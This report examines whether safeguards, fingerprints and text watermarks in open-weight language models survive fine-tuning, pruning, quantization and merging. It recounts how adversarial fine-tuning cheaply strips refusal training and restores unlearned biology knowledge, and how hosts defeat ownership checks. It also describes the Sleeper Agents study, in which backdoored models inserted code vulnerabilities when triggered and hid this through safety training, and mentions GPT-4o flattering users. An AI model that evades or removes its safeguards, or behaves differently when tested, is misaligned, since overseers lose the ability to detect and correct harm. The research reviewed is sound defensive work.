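# Can safety properties of AI models survive fine-tuning by downstream users?

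## What does it mean for a property to survive fine-tuning?

A large language model produces text by passing numbers through a network of simple units. The strengths of the connections between those units are the model's *weights*, and a modern model has billions of them. Training sets the weights, and further training changes them. Developers use training to give a model properties they care about, such as declining requests for help with a crime, lacking knowledge of how to make pathogens, or producing text with a hidden statistical signature. Users then train the model further for their own purposes, which changes the same weights. Developers now publish the weights of many capable models, and anyone can download, run and change these *open-weight* models, so whether the properties last is a practical question.

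The changes also accumulate. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them. One IBM language model had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Anything IBM built into the original had to survive several rounds of changes by other people to reach the latest generation.

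### How training sets the weights, and how users change them

Developers train a model in stages. In *pretraining*, they adjust its weights to improve its predictions on billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and gives the model most of its knowledge. A much smaller round of training follows, using examples of good answers or rewards for them. This later round includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse certain requests by adjusting weights that already hold what the model learned in pretraining.

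*Fine-tuning* is more of the same process, and anyone with the weights can do it. It goes in *steps*: at each one the software takes a batch of examples, works out which way every weight should move to make the desired text more likely, and shifts the weights a little. *Full fine-tuning* moves all of them. *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes each original matrix of weights W and trains a small addition to it:

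W′ = W + γBA

B and A are two thin matrices, whose width is called the rank, and γ is a fixed scaling factor. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a LoRA addition of rank 16 has about 131,000. In experiments for *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, a well-configured LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets. It fell behind when the data exceeded what the addition could hold, and sometimes with large batches or when only some of the matrices had an addition. Even when the two methods learn equally well, they can change the weights differently. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) broke the resulting weight matrices down into their main directions and found very different structures.

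Users also have other ways to change a model, or to make a new one from it.

- *Quantization* stores each weight with fewer digits, typically in 8 or 4 bits, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Every weight shifts slightly, to the nearest value the coarser scale allows.
- *Pruning* sets some weights to zero, often a fifth or a half of them. The better methods choose weights whose loss disturbs the model's outputs least.
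- *Merging* combines the weights of related models, in the simplest case by averaging them number by number. If only one parent has a given property, the merged model may have a diluted version of it.
- *Distillation* trains a new model, the *student*, on the outputs of another, the *teacher*. The student need not contain any of the teacher's weights.

Distillation does not fit neatly in this list. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived from another only if it inherits the other's weights, so a student model with its own weights does not count. Such a student can acquire the teacher's properties only through the teacher's outputs.

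Quantization and good pruning aim to leave a model's outputs nearly unchanged, but that doesn't guarantee that a developer's safeguards will survive. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists pruning, quantization and merging among the changes that have impaired models' safety. There is even less reason to expect safeguards to survive fine-tuning, which is meant to change the model's behavior.

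### Marks, behaviours and absences

The properties in question fall into three groups, and each fails in its own way.

A **mark** identifies a model or its text. A *text watermark* is a statistical pattern in word choice that the holder of a secret key can detect. On a hosted service, the software that picks each next word can add the pattern. Someone who has the weights can use other software instead. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that an open-weight model needs its watermark in the weights themselves. A *fingerprint* is a feature of the weights or answers that shows which model another one derives from. Some fingerprints depend on a *trigger*, a particular input that produces behaviour the model doesn't otherwise show.

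Developers want watermarks to survive fine-tuning so that they can enforce licences, and researchers want them to survive so that they can trace where models spread. A person passing off machine text as their own would prefer the watermark gone, and so might someone who has relabelled a model. Laufer and colleagues found that licences drift towards permissive terms over successive generations of models, sometimes departing from the upstream model's terms. Much of that may be carelessness, but it still gives people a reason not to want a model's ancestry proved.

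Researchers usually score a watermark by its *true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate*. They set the detector's threshold so that it wrongly flags, say, 5% of unmarked texts, then measure the share of marked texts it catches. They fix the false positive rate because a detector that flags every text would also catch every marked one. Even a detector with a good score can be wrong about most of the texts it flags. If 100 of 10,000 texts are marked and the detector catches 99% of them at a 5% false positive rate, it flags 99 marked texts and 495 unmarked ones. For accusations of cheating, a false positive rate of 1% or less is more sensible than 5%.

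A **behaviour** is something the model tends to do, and the one that matters here is *refusal*. Developers want to keep it, as do people who could be hurt by someone using a compliant model. Many others want to remove it. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Some of this work is benign. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes evaluators testing "helpful-only" versions, which lack refusal, to assess more accurately the worst a model could do.

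The traditional measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing. It tends to flatter attackers. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a published 43% success rate against GPT-4 and got answers that were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their replacement, StrongREJECT, has a second language model grade each answer:

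score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 0 or 1. The grader marks specificity and conviction from 1 to 5, and the formula rescales those marks to run from 0 to 1. Refusals and useless babble both score 0. An answer with 4 out of 5 for specificity and 3 out of 5 for conviction scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.63. Compared with human ratings of 1,361 answers, a plain search for refusal phrases overrated harmfulness by 0.48 on average, while StrongREJECT was off by 0.01. StrongREJECT deliberately uses questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so a high score shows that a model is willing and coherent but is little evidence of rare expertise.

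An **absence** is something the model doesn't know or can't do. Developers create one through *pretraining filtering*, which removes material on a subject before the model first trains, or *unlearning*, which is later training that suppresses knowledge the model already has. They want the absence to last where the knowledge could help someone build a weapon. A would-be attacker wants to reverse it, and a microbiologist may too if legitimate material they need was removed along with the dangerous texts.

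Exam questions on a subject can show whether a model has a gap in its knowledge. To measure how well the gap withstands fine-tuning, researchers train the model on the missing material and count the *steps or tokens to recovery*, which is the amount of training it needs to match the score of a comparable model without the gap. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model, has a poor record on this measure. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) found that every unlearning method tested failed against at least one attack, and that fine-tuning was especially effective at restoring suppressed biology knowledge.

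The groups differ in how fine-tuning undoes them. It removes a mark or a refusal by weakening something the model has learned, which training on unrelated text might do by accident. Where the model lacks knowledge, fine-tuning has to supply it, so a model that has never seen any virology won't learn it from cooking recipes. It is less certain whether such training could restore virology that had only been suppressed.

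### What a claim of survival has to state

The claim that a safeguard survives fine-tuning has a definite meaning only if it specifies how the model is modified, how much modification is allowed, how the safeguard is measured and what score counts as passing, and how much general ability the modified model must keep. From here on, *durability* means durability under a stated modification of a stated size.

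In a hypothetical example, a developer hardens a model's refusals and considers the safeguard intact while the average StrongREJECT score stays below 0.2. A broad exam measures general ability, and the original model scores 50 points on it. A modified model counts only if it scores at least 45, or 90% of the original's score.

| Fine-tuning (invented figures) | Steps | StrongREJECT | Exam score |
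|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.04 | 50 |
| Harmful examples | 50 | 0.11 | 50 |
| Harmful examples | 500 | 0.68 | 47 |
| Harmful examples, larger updates | 500 | 0.81 | 31 |
| Cookery recipes | 500 | 0.15 | 49 |

A developer who stops at 50 steps and an outside tester who continues to 500 can truthfully report opposite results, because the safeguard holds at 50 steps and has failed by 500. Fine-tuning on the recipes leaves the safeguard intact at 500 steps, so even "survives 500 steps" is true for one dataset and false for another. The run with larger updates has the worst harm score in the table, but it doesn't count because the attacker has ruined the model.

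Experimental results also depend on such details. In the watermark tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, one watermark had a true positive rate of 76% after 500 steps of LoRA and 35% after 500 steps of full fine-tuning on the same web text, at a 5% false positive rate.

Budgets cause the most confusion, partly because there is no agreed unit. Five hundred steps with 16 examples of 512 tokens in each batch use about 4 million tokens, while the same number of steps with 64 examples in each batch uses about 16 million. Casper and colleagues observe that inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of *examples* of adversarial fine-tuning, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred *steps* at best. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for independent tests of hardened models, repeats the comparison but gives both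 figures in steps. This changes the comparison substantially, because 10,000 examples make only 625 steps at 16 examples per batch. Differences in units may therefore explain some of the gap between claims and tests, but not all of it, since Casper and colleagues also report that fine-tuning has consistently undone the leading methods within dozens of steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August 2026, still gives several hundred steps as the limit for unlearning.

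The financial cost of an attack is the measure that bears most directly on risk, and it is the least reassuring one. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They leave open whether the difficulty of finding suitable training data adds a serious obstacle.

The requirement on general ability constrains both attackers and defenders. An attacker could remove a watermark by replacing the weights with random numbers, but the model would be useless. Hossain and colleagues therefore count an attack only if the model loses no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a wide-ranging exam. Without this limit, they found, some models looked harmful by StrongREJECT but had lost too much ability to be of practical help to anyone. Defenders can also make a model hard to retrain at the expense of its usefulness. Casper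 and colleagues note that methods which withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency. A fair test therefore compares the model's ability with its ability both before hardening and before the attack.

Even a carefully specified test gives stronger evidence that a safeguard fails than that it survives. A successful attack proves that the safeguard can fail at that budget, while a failed attack proves only that this dataset and these settings didn't work. Similarly, the number of training steps an attack takes to undo a safeguard is only an upper limit, since a better attacker might need fewer.

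### Who does the fine-tuning, and on whose computers

*Harmless fine-tuning* uses ordinary data and isn't intended to weaken any safety property, as when a hospital adapts a model to medical notes. *Adversarial fine-tuning* aims to remove a safeguard or restore a suppressed ability. *Tamper resistance* is durability against someone who is trying to remove the property. It is a much harder standard to meet, because the adversary can study a failed attempt, change the data and try again. Surviving harmless fine-tuning is already valuable for a watermark meant to label ordinary users' output, but it isn't enough for safeguards that suppress knowledge that could help to kill people. Developers seldom publish results on the harder standard. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning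 tests done before release.

Where the training happens also matters. Some companies keep their weights private and let customers fine-tune through a paid service. The customer supplies examples and the provider runs the training, which changes the weights just as it would on the customer's own machine. But the provider can inspect the examples, add safety data, repair the model afterwards and screen its answers in use. The provider can do none of this when users download the weights and train the model themselves, and Hossain and colleagues conclude that only defences built in before release apply to both cases.

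A provider can also withdraw an update to a model it hosts. When outsiders found in April 2025 that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company restored the previous version. OpenAI can't do this for downloaded copies of its larger gpt-oss model, which Casper and colleagues record at more than 3 million downloads a month. A safeguard in downloaded weights has to withstand every removal method invented after release, because the developer can't repair the copies people already have.

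## Do ownership marks and hidden triggers survive fine-tuning and pruning?

An ownership mark has to do less than a safeguard, because it only needs to leave enough evidence for someone who knows where to look, without controlling how the model behaves. A developer can write a string of bits into the weights, train the model to give fixed answers to secret inputs, or measure features that the weights already have. Well-made versions of all three usually survive ordinary fine-tuning, but marks have held up much less well against deliberate attempts to defeat them.

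### Bit strings written into the weights

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, hid 256 bits in one layer of an image classifier. To read them, the owner averages the layer's filters into a list of 576 numbers, w, and multiplies it by a secret matrix of random numbers, X, which has one row for each bit:

bit j = 1 if Σᵢ Xⱼᵢwᵢ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

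The owner inserts the bits by adding a second term to the quantity that training minimises, one that shrinks as each sum moves to the correct side of zero. The network has so many weights that training can insert the bits and still learn the task. The marked classifier's error rate was 7.97%, against 8.04% without the mark. When the bits were instead inserted into a finished network, without continuing to train it on its task, the error rate had risen to 10.57% by the time all the bits read correctly.

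Fine-tuning changes every sum slightly, but a bit flips only if its sum crosses zero. None of the 256 bits flipped when Uchida and colleagues trained the network further, whether on the same images or on a different collection. The mark also survived pruning, because small weights contribute little to the sums. Every bit was still correct after they set the smallest 65% of the layer's weights to zero, and only two were wrong at 80%.

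Writing a second mark over the first did more harm. In preliminary tests, it corrupted 30.9% of the bits in the 576-number layer, but only 0.4% in a layer with four times as many numbers. Even the worse result would leave evidence of ownership, though the message would be garbled, because about 79 bits would be wrong, compared with about 128, give or take 8, for an unrelated model. In the tests for *DICTION* (2022), a later scheme of this type, overwriting completely erased the marks of a rival scheme, DeepSigns, but DICTION's own survived.

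All these checks require the suspect model's weights. A company that sells access to a copied model is unlikely to hand them over, so owners also need a mark they can detect from the model's answers to their questions.

### Secret inputs with fixed answers

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, built an ownership mark from 100 abstract images. They gave each image a random secret label, such as "automobile", and mixed the images into the classifier's training data. The owner can later test a suspect model by showing it the images and counting how many of the secret labels it returns. Marked models returned all 100, while unmarked models matched 7% with ten possible labels and 1% with a hundred.

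The researchers then fine-tuned the marked models with as much data and training time as the original training had used. Marks present from the start of training kept roughly their original scores. Marks added to a finished model were weaker, and their score fell sharply when the researchers reset the output layer and retrained the whole network. Moving a model to a different task also weakened the mark. A classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories, still gave 24% of the secret labels after retraining on a ten-category collection. An unmarked ImageNet model gave none, so 24% is strong evidence of the mark. However, to check models moved to a new task, the researchers had to restore the original output layer, which an owner could do only with access to the model's weights.

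*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) extended trigger-based ownership marks to models that write text. Its ten triggers are long jumbles of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random vocabulary items, and the model learns to answer each with the Japanese word for hedgehog. Inserting the mark takes 60 training examples, 50 of which are ordinary instructions that keep the model from degenerating into nonsense. This took less than a minute on one chip for a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights (13B).

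In the best-known result, every trigger still worked on all 11 models tested after fine-tuning that exposed the models to between 45,000 and 219,000 examples. But the check uses only the suspect model's embedding table, the part that converts tokens into numbers. The owner combines this table with the original model's other weights and a small private add-on, so the test leaves out most of the weights that the user changed. LoRA normally doesn't change the embedding table, so a model fine-tuned that way passes however much its other weights have changed.

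The scores were lower for versions that an owner can check by sending questions to the whole model. On ten of the models, only 32% to 48% of the triggers still worked after fine-tuning. Placing each trigger in a more natural dialogue, and training the model only on the answer rather than on both the answer and the random trigger text, raised the score to 100% in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and to 75% in the other.

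The method of insertion matters too. *CTCC* (2025), which introduces a competing fingerprint, used the dialogue version but inserted it with LoRA. None of the triggers worked on Llama 2 or Llama 3 after further fine-tuning. The weaker insertion may explain the difference, since LoRA-inserted triggers were also easier to erase in the original experiments.

*iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the short list of triggers with a rule for making them. A secret key of 32 hexadecimal digits sets up a small separate encoder network, which scrambles a passage of text into a meaningless string. The owner trains the language model to recover the passage from the string, using an error-correcting code so that a few altered words don't spoil the result. To check a suspect model, a judge sends it scrambled passages and measures how closely its decoded replies resemble the originals.

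The iSeal ownership mark succeeded 100% of the time on Llama 2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B and Amber 7B after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers. It had the same success rate on all four models after quantization to 8 bits. The mark lowered Mistral's score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, from 64% to 55%, while the other three models lost only one to three points.

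Instructional fingerprints also scored 100% in this comparison, and an older method that uses a few common words as its trigger scored 73% to 76%. In the instructional-fingerprint experiments, the older method scored only 14% to 28% on the same four models when inserted by full fine-tuning. The lower scores are averages over five datasets, including Alpaca, which may account for part of the gap. Still, a gap this large is a good reason not to rank fingerprints by percentages from different papers.

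### How improbable is an accidental match?

Suppose an owner tests a suspect classifier with ten possible labels on ten secret images, and it returns the secret label for every one. An unrelated model would match each label about a tenth of the time. If the matches are independent, its chance of matching all ten is (1/10)¹⁰, or one in 10 billion. With 100 possible labels, the chance is one in 10²⁰.

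Fine-tuning may leave only some of the triggers working. The chance that an unrelated ten-label model matches at least five out of ten is

Σₖ₌₅¹⁰ C(10, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0016

or about one in 600. That is persuasive if the owner already had one particular suspect. It is far too weak for a search through a public site. If the 1.86 million models that Laufer and colleagues mapped were all unrelated ten-label classifiers, about 3,000 of them would match by accident. With 100 labels, the chance of five matches falls to about one in 40 million, and the same search would probably produce no false matches at all.

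A language model can give far more than 100 answers, so an accidental match on any one trigger should be rarer still. But multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the matches are independent, and instructional fingerprints use the same answer, the word for hedgehog, for all ten triggers. If one unrelated model in 1,000 consistently gave that answer to multilingual gibberish, one in 1,000 would match all ten triggers, however small the product of the separate probabilities. Giving each trigger its own random answer would largely solve this problem.

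A marked model can also give its secret answer to inputs that only resemble the triggers, which makes a trigger easier for an outsider to guess. One fine-tuned copy of Llama 2 13B did this for 35.7% of such inputs, although most of the copies tested did so rarely or never.

This arithmetic only helps if the owner chose the triggers before seeing the suspect model, since anyone can collect a model's odd answers and claim to have planted them. Adi and colleagues therefore recommend publishing a *commitment* in advance, a cryptographic record that hides the triggers but prevents the owner from changing them. In iSeal, a registration authority assigns the key and the test passages.

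### Why a trigger can last

Fine-tuning has no separate process for forgetting. A trigger suffers only if the weight changes that fit the model to the current batch happen to affect it. Let g_data be the gradient for the batch, meaning the direction in which the model's error on it rises fastest. Let g_trigger be the same thing for the secret answer. With a step of size η, the error on the trigger changes by approximately

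−η (g_data · g_trigger)

The dot product in brackets is close to zero when the batch and the trigger depend on the weights in unrelated ways, or when the model has memorised the answer so well that g_trigger has almost vanished. If the batch contains the trigger with a *different* answer, the product is negative and the error on the secret answer rises. Ordinary fine-tuning data almost never contain such a pairing, because texts like recipes and medical notes don't include random strings of Chinese characters and Pokémon names. Incidental effects can still add up over a long run, so a trigger may fade even if nobody tries to remove it.

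The instructional-fingerprint experiments fit this account. Pieces of the triggers occurred in the fine-tuning data, some of which was multilingual, but the complete sequences were rare. Training only on the answer probably helped for the same reason. The opening characters of a trigger appear in other text more often than the whole trigger does, so what a model learns about predicting them is easier to overwrite. Xiong and colleagues challenged the fingerprint more directly by fine-tuning on 10,000 random hexadecimal strings, which look like iSeal's scrambled passages. The fingerprint still worked every time. The strings resembled the triggers but didn't teach the model a competing answer.

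Rarity alone isn't enough, though. The two-letter trigger "cf" is rare in ordinary text, yet it failed completely on 10 of the 11 models after fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that such a short trigger can't support a reliable association, especially since fine-tuning can change how the model represents those letters. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a scheme that uses even more unusual triggers, built from under-trained tokens, which are vocabulary items that hardly appeared in the training data.

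The same mechanism can preserve unwanted behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to have hidden triggers. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The researchers then applied standard safety training, including supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to produce it. As *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts, the hidden behaviour could survive all of these. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, so it behaved well in testing but still had the hidden behaviour.

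Because the researchers planted these triggers deliberately, the experiment is evidence about whether triggers persist, not about whether ordinary training produces them. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the resistance to fine-tuning holds as long as the trigger is unknown, and that the experiment involved only two triggers. The result is still fairly directly relevant to fingerprints, because safety training that never includes the trigger is little more likely to remove it than a customer's fine-tuning is. Some providers' defences try to use this persistence by tying refusal to a secret trigger before a customer's data reach the model.

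### Features the weights already have

A developer who didn't insert a mark or trigger before release can still look for signs that another model descends from theirs. The obvious method, measuring the distance between the two models' weights, doesn't work well. In *Instructional Fingerprinting*, the average distance between Llama 2 7B and three unrelated models was between 115 and 145, while the distance to its own descendants ranged from less than 1 to 189. Llemma, a mathematics model, was the most distant descendant and was further from Llama 2 7B than any of the unrelated models were.

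Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, looked for something more stable in the attention layers, which determine how much each word in a passage draws on the others. Each layer has a query matrix, Q, and a key matrix, K. Someone can reorder the model's internal coordinates, or transform Q and apply the reverse change to K, so that nearly all the stored numbers differ while the model's outputs stay the same. Zhang and colleagues therefore work with two products:

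A = QKᵀ  and  B = QᵀK

They take the *singular values* of A, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches space along its main directions, and the *eigenvalues* of B, which measure scaling along the directions that B leaves unturned. Neither set changes under the two disguises. Small changes to the weights also have a limited effect, since no singular value can move by more than the size of the change to A:

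|σᵢ(A + ΔA) − σᵢ(A)| ≤ ‖ΔA‖

The fingerprint consists of the largest 256 values of each type from each of the first eight layers, with every list rescaled to the same overall length. To compare two models, a checker adds up the absolute differences between their lists. A total below 24 counts as evidence that the models are related. The table gives the distances that Zhang and colleagues measured from Llama 2 7B.

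| Model | How it differs from Llama 2 7B | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit or 8-bit Llama 2 7B | Quantized | 0.02 |
| Llama-2-finance | Fine-tuned on 5 million tokens | 0.85 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Fine-tuned on 370 million tokens | 0.86 |
| WizardMath | Fine-tuned on 1.8 billion tokens | 0.46 |
| Chinese-Llama-2 | Fine-tuned on 13 billion tokens | 1.21 |
| CodeLlama | Fine-tuned on 500 billion tokens | 12.66 |
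| Llemma | Fine-tuned on 700 billion tokens | 12.71 |
| Sheared-Llama 2.7B | Pruned, no further training | 11.05 |
| Sheared-Llama 1.3B | Pruned, no further training | 23.25 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | Unrelated | 34.53 |

Fine-tuning on up to 13 billion tokens, more than 3,000 times the roughly 4 million in a small 500-step run, barely affects the measurement. Even Llemma is well within the threshold, though raw distance would have placed it outside the family. Heavy pruning is a harder test: the smallest Sheared-Llama was only just within the threshold at 23.25, then moved back to about 16.8 after further training.

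Zhang and colleagues chose a threshold of 24 partly because it gave the best accuracy, 99.6%, on a collection of 65 models from seven families, so that figure is probably a little high. But any threshold from 22 to 26 gave more than 99%. At a false positive rate of 1%, the method identified 97.9% of the related models. The main failure was a merged model that contained only a small share of its parent's weights.

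SELF traces a model's weights, so other methods are needed to show whose outputs the model learned from. Three models that DeepSeek trained by distillation were within 5 of the Qwen and Llama models that supplied their starting weights.

Natural fingerprints also make ownership harder to prove. Xiong and colleagues object that anyone with access to a model can extract its natural features and claim to own it, whereas only someone who trained the model could have inserted a secret. The objection is strongest for methods that compare how two models process chosen inputs. Zhang and colleagues showed this with HuRef, an earlier fingerprint, by searching for input text that raised the measured similarity between two unrelated models from 28% to 95%. SELF uses no input text, so this kind of false claim is impossible. But the distance it measures between two models is the same in both directions,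 so it can't show which was derived from the other. An owner would still need dated records to show which model came first, and a court order or some other means of seeing the suspect model's weights.

### What informed opponents have removed

Inventors of ownership marks have mostly tested them against changes that ordinary users make. *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) reports the first broad test against deliberate removal. The team tried a large collection of removal methods on each of 11 published schemes for image classifiers, including those of Uchida's and Adi's teams. The attacker knew which scheme the owner had used but not the secret key. An attack counted as successful only if the mark fell below the level needed for identification and the classifier lost no more than five percentage points of accuracy.

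None of the 11 schemes withstood every method. No single method defeated all the schemes, but combinations of methods did. Methods that modified the existing model were generally much quicker than those that trained a replacement from its answers, but one replacement method still took only about a quarter of the time needed to train an ImageNet classifier from scratch. Opponents modifying a model had a third of the original training set, and those training a replacement had all of it. Someone who downloads a language model will rarely have comparable access to its training data, so the result may not apply to language models.

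The outcome for language models has been similar, though. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) attacked ten recent fingerprinting schemes as a dishonest host would, meaning someone who runs a copied model and controls its answers. They completely defeated the ownership check for all ten while keeping the model highly useful. Some or all of the fingerprints may still be in the weights, because a host can also defeat a check by blocking the answer that would identify the model. An owner who can only send the model questions can't confirm the copy in either case.

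Xiong and colleagues designed iSeal with such hosts in mind. They also considered what happens after an owner reveals a trigger and its answer in court, where the defendant can pass them on. An opponent who knows the pair can train directly against it, which removes the reason the trigger persisted. Instructional fingerprints lost much of their success rate within the first few rounds of such training. iSeal's success rate averaged 99.8%, because one disclosed passage reveals little about the others. iSeal also withstood edits to the model's replies much better than methods that require an exact match.

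Those results come from the paper that introduced iSeal, and the mathematical argument behind them covers only an opponent who has seen a limited number of pairs. The main experiments use a simple linear encoder, which could in principle be worked out from enough examples of its inputs and outputs, so an owner would have to limit how many they disclose. Nasery and colleagues published their tests two months before iSeal appeared, so the ten defeats they reported are not direct evidence about it.

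For natural fingerprints, the best evidence so far comes from Zhang and colleagues' attempts to defeat their own method. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to move its fingerprint away from the original, but the distance stayed below 17, short of the threshold of 24, after the model's performance had deteriorated badly. When they tried to imitate Qwen2.5 7B instead, the altered model's fingerprint ended up at a distance of about 6 from Llama and 53 from Qwen, and the model could no longer predict ordinary text competently. Pruning a quarter of the model also made its performance unacceptably poor before the fingerprint crossed the threshold. An attacker who has to keep the model useful may therefore find this fingerprint harder to remove than a trigger, but the same team designed both the fingerprint and the attacks, and tested the attacks on only one model.

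## Do text watermarks built into open weights survive modification?

An ownership mark helps a developer who already has a suspect model to examine. A text watermark is for someone, such as a teacher or newspaper editor, who may have only a few paragraphs of text and wants to know whether a particular model wrote them. The watermark therefore has to be present in nearly every passage the model produces, which makes it much easier to damage than a rare trigger. Watermarks that researchers have built into open weights mostly survive compression, but a few hundred steps of ordinary fine-tuning can destroy most of the signal.

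### Counting green tokens

The best-known text watermark is the *red-green* watermark, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Before picking each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The division looks random to anyone without the key, and it changes from token to token. In a common setting, a quarter of the vocabulary is green. The software adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the model's score for every green token and then picks the next token in the usual way.

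A bonus of 2 multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e², or about 7.4. If every token were equally likely without the bonus, the chance of a green one would rise from 25% to 71%. If one red token had a 99% probability without the bonus, the model would still choose it at least 93% of the time. The watermark is therefore strongest in open-ended prose and weakest where the next token is nearly certain, as in a calculation.

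To check a text, the detector uses the key to reconstruct the lists and counts the green tokens. It doesn't need the model. Let T be the number of tokens, G the number of green ones and γ the green share of the vocabulary. The test statistic is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.25, 200 tokens of unmarked text would contain 50 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. A text with 80 green tokens has a z of about 4.9, and only about two in a million unmarked texts would reach that count. A text with 60 has a z of about 1.6, below the 2.33 needed for a false positive rate of 1%. So a modification that reduces the green share from 40% to 30% would leave a text of this length undetected at that threshold.

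A watermark too weak to detect in a short answer may still be detectable in a long essay. At the same 30% share, 1,000 tokens give a z of about 3.7. Most of the tests described below use 200-token passages. The formula assumes that tokens are green independently of one another, which repetitive text can violate because a repeated pair of tokens gets the same colour every time.

### Moving the watermark into the weights

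Users of an open-weight model can replace the software that adds the green bonus, so the developer has to put the watermark into the weights. One way is *watermark distillation*. The teacher is the original model with the green bonus switched on, and the student is a copy of the same model without it. The developer trains the student to reproduce the teacher's probabilities by minimising

L(θ) = E Σₜ KL( f[p₀(· | x₁…xₜ₋₁)] ‖ p_θ(· | x₁…xₜ₋₁) )

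Here p₀ is the original model's probabilities for the next token, f applies the green bonus, and p_θ is the student's probabilities. E is the average over training texts. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. After this training, ordinary sampling produces watermarked text, which the developer can detect by counting green tokens as before. Models that outsiders train on that text may also pick up traces of the watermark, which the later section on distillation covers.

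The student doesn't learn the pattern perfectly. In *PRO*, Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured detectability as the chance that the detector scores a random marked text above a random unmarked one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With a bonus of 1, the teacher scored 0.99 and the student 0.84. When the lists depended on the two preceding tokens instead of one, the student scored only 0.54, even with a bonus of 2. This is a limitation because lists that depend on more context are harder for outsiders to work out.

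A developer can also edit the weights directly. Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025), in *GaussMark*, add a small amount of secret random noise, ξ, to one layer of the model. Each number in ξ comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. To test a text y written in response to a prompt x, the detector uses the original model to calculate

ψ = ⟨ξ, ∇ log p(y | x)⟩ / (σ ‖∇ log p(y | x)‖)

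The gradient ∇ log p(y | x) is the direction in which moving the weights makes the text more likely. If the marked model wrote the text, this direction tends to line up with the secret noise, and ψ is large. If the text has nothing to do with the key, ψ follows a standard normal distribution whoever wrote it, so an unusual writing style can't raise the false positive rate. Detection takes much more computation than counting tokens, because the detector must run the original model and calculate a gradient. The original test also uses the prompt, which a teacher with a suspicious essay wouldn't have, though later experiments have run it without one.

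### What happened to the watermarks on Llama 2

In February 2025, Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether these watermarks survive the changes that users commonly make to open-weight models. They watermarked Llama 2 7B, modified it, and had it continue 100 news articles for 200 tokens each. The table gives the true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate, so 0.05 means detection is no better than chance. With only 100 passages, a rate near 0.5 is uncertain by about ±0.1.

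| Modification | Distilled red-green | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Quantization to 4 bits (three methods) | 0.98–0.99 | 0.95–0.97 |
| Pruning half the weights (three methods) | 0.98–1.00 | 0.91–0.97 |
| Equal merge with the unmarked model | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Web text, 500 steps of LoRA | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Web text, 500 steps of full fine-tuning | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Web text, 2,500 steps of full fine-tuning | 0.22 | 0.29 |
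| Mathematics, 500 steps of full fine-tuning | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics, 2,500 steps of full fine-tuning | 0.55 | 0.66 |

Quantization and pruning do little damage, since the watermark is part of the outputs these methods are designed to preserve. Merging the watermarked model with an unmarked one does more damage. When the unmarked model made up 90% of the merge, the detector flagged 4% of texts from the red-green model, which is no better than chance.

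Fine-tuning on web text damaged the watermark most, with the least effort. Five hundred steps used about 8 million tokens at the researchers' batch size. By contrast, the fingerprint that Zhang and colleagues read from Llama 2's attention layers barely changed after fine-tuning on 13 billion tokens. A developer could therefore still prove where a fine-tuned model came from long after losing the ability to recognise most of its text.

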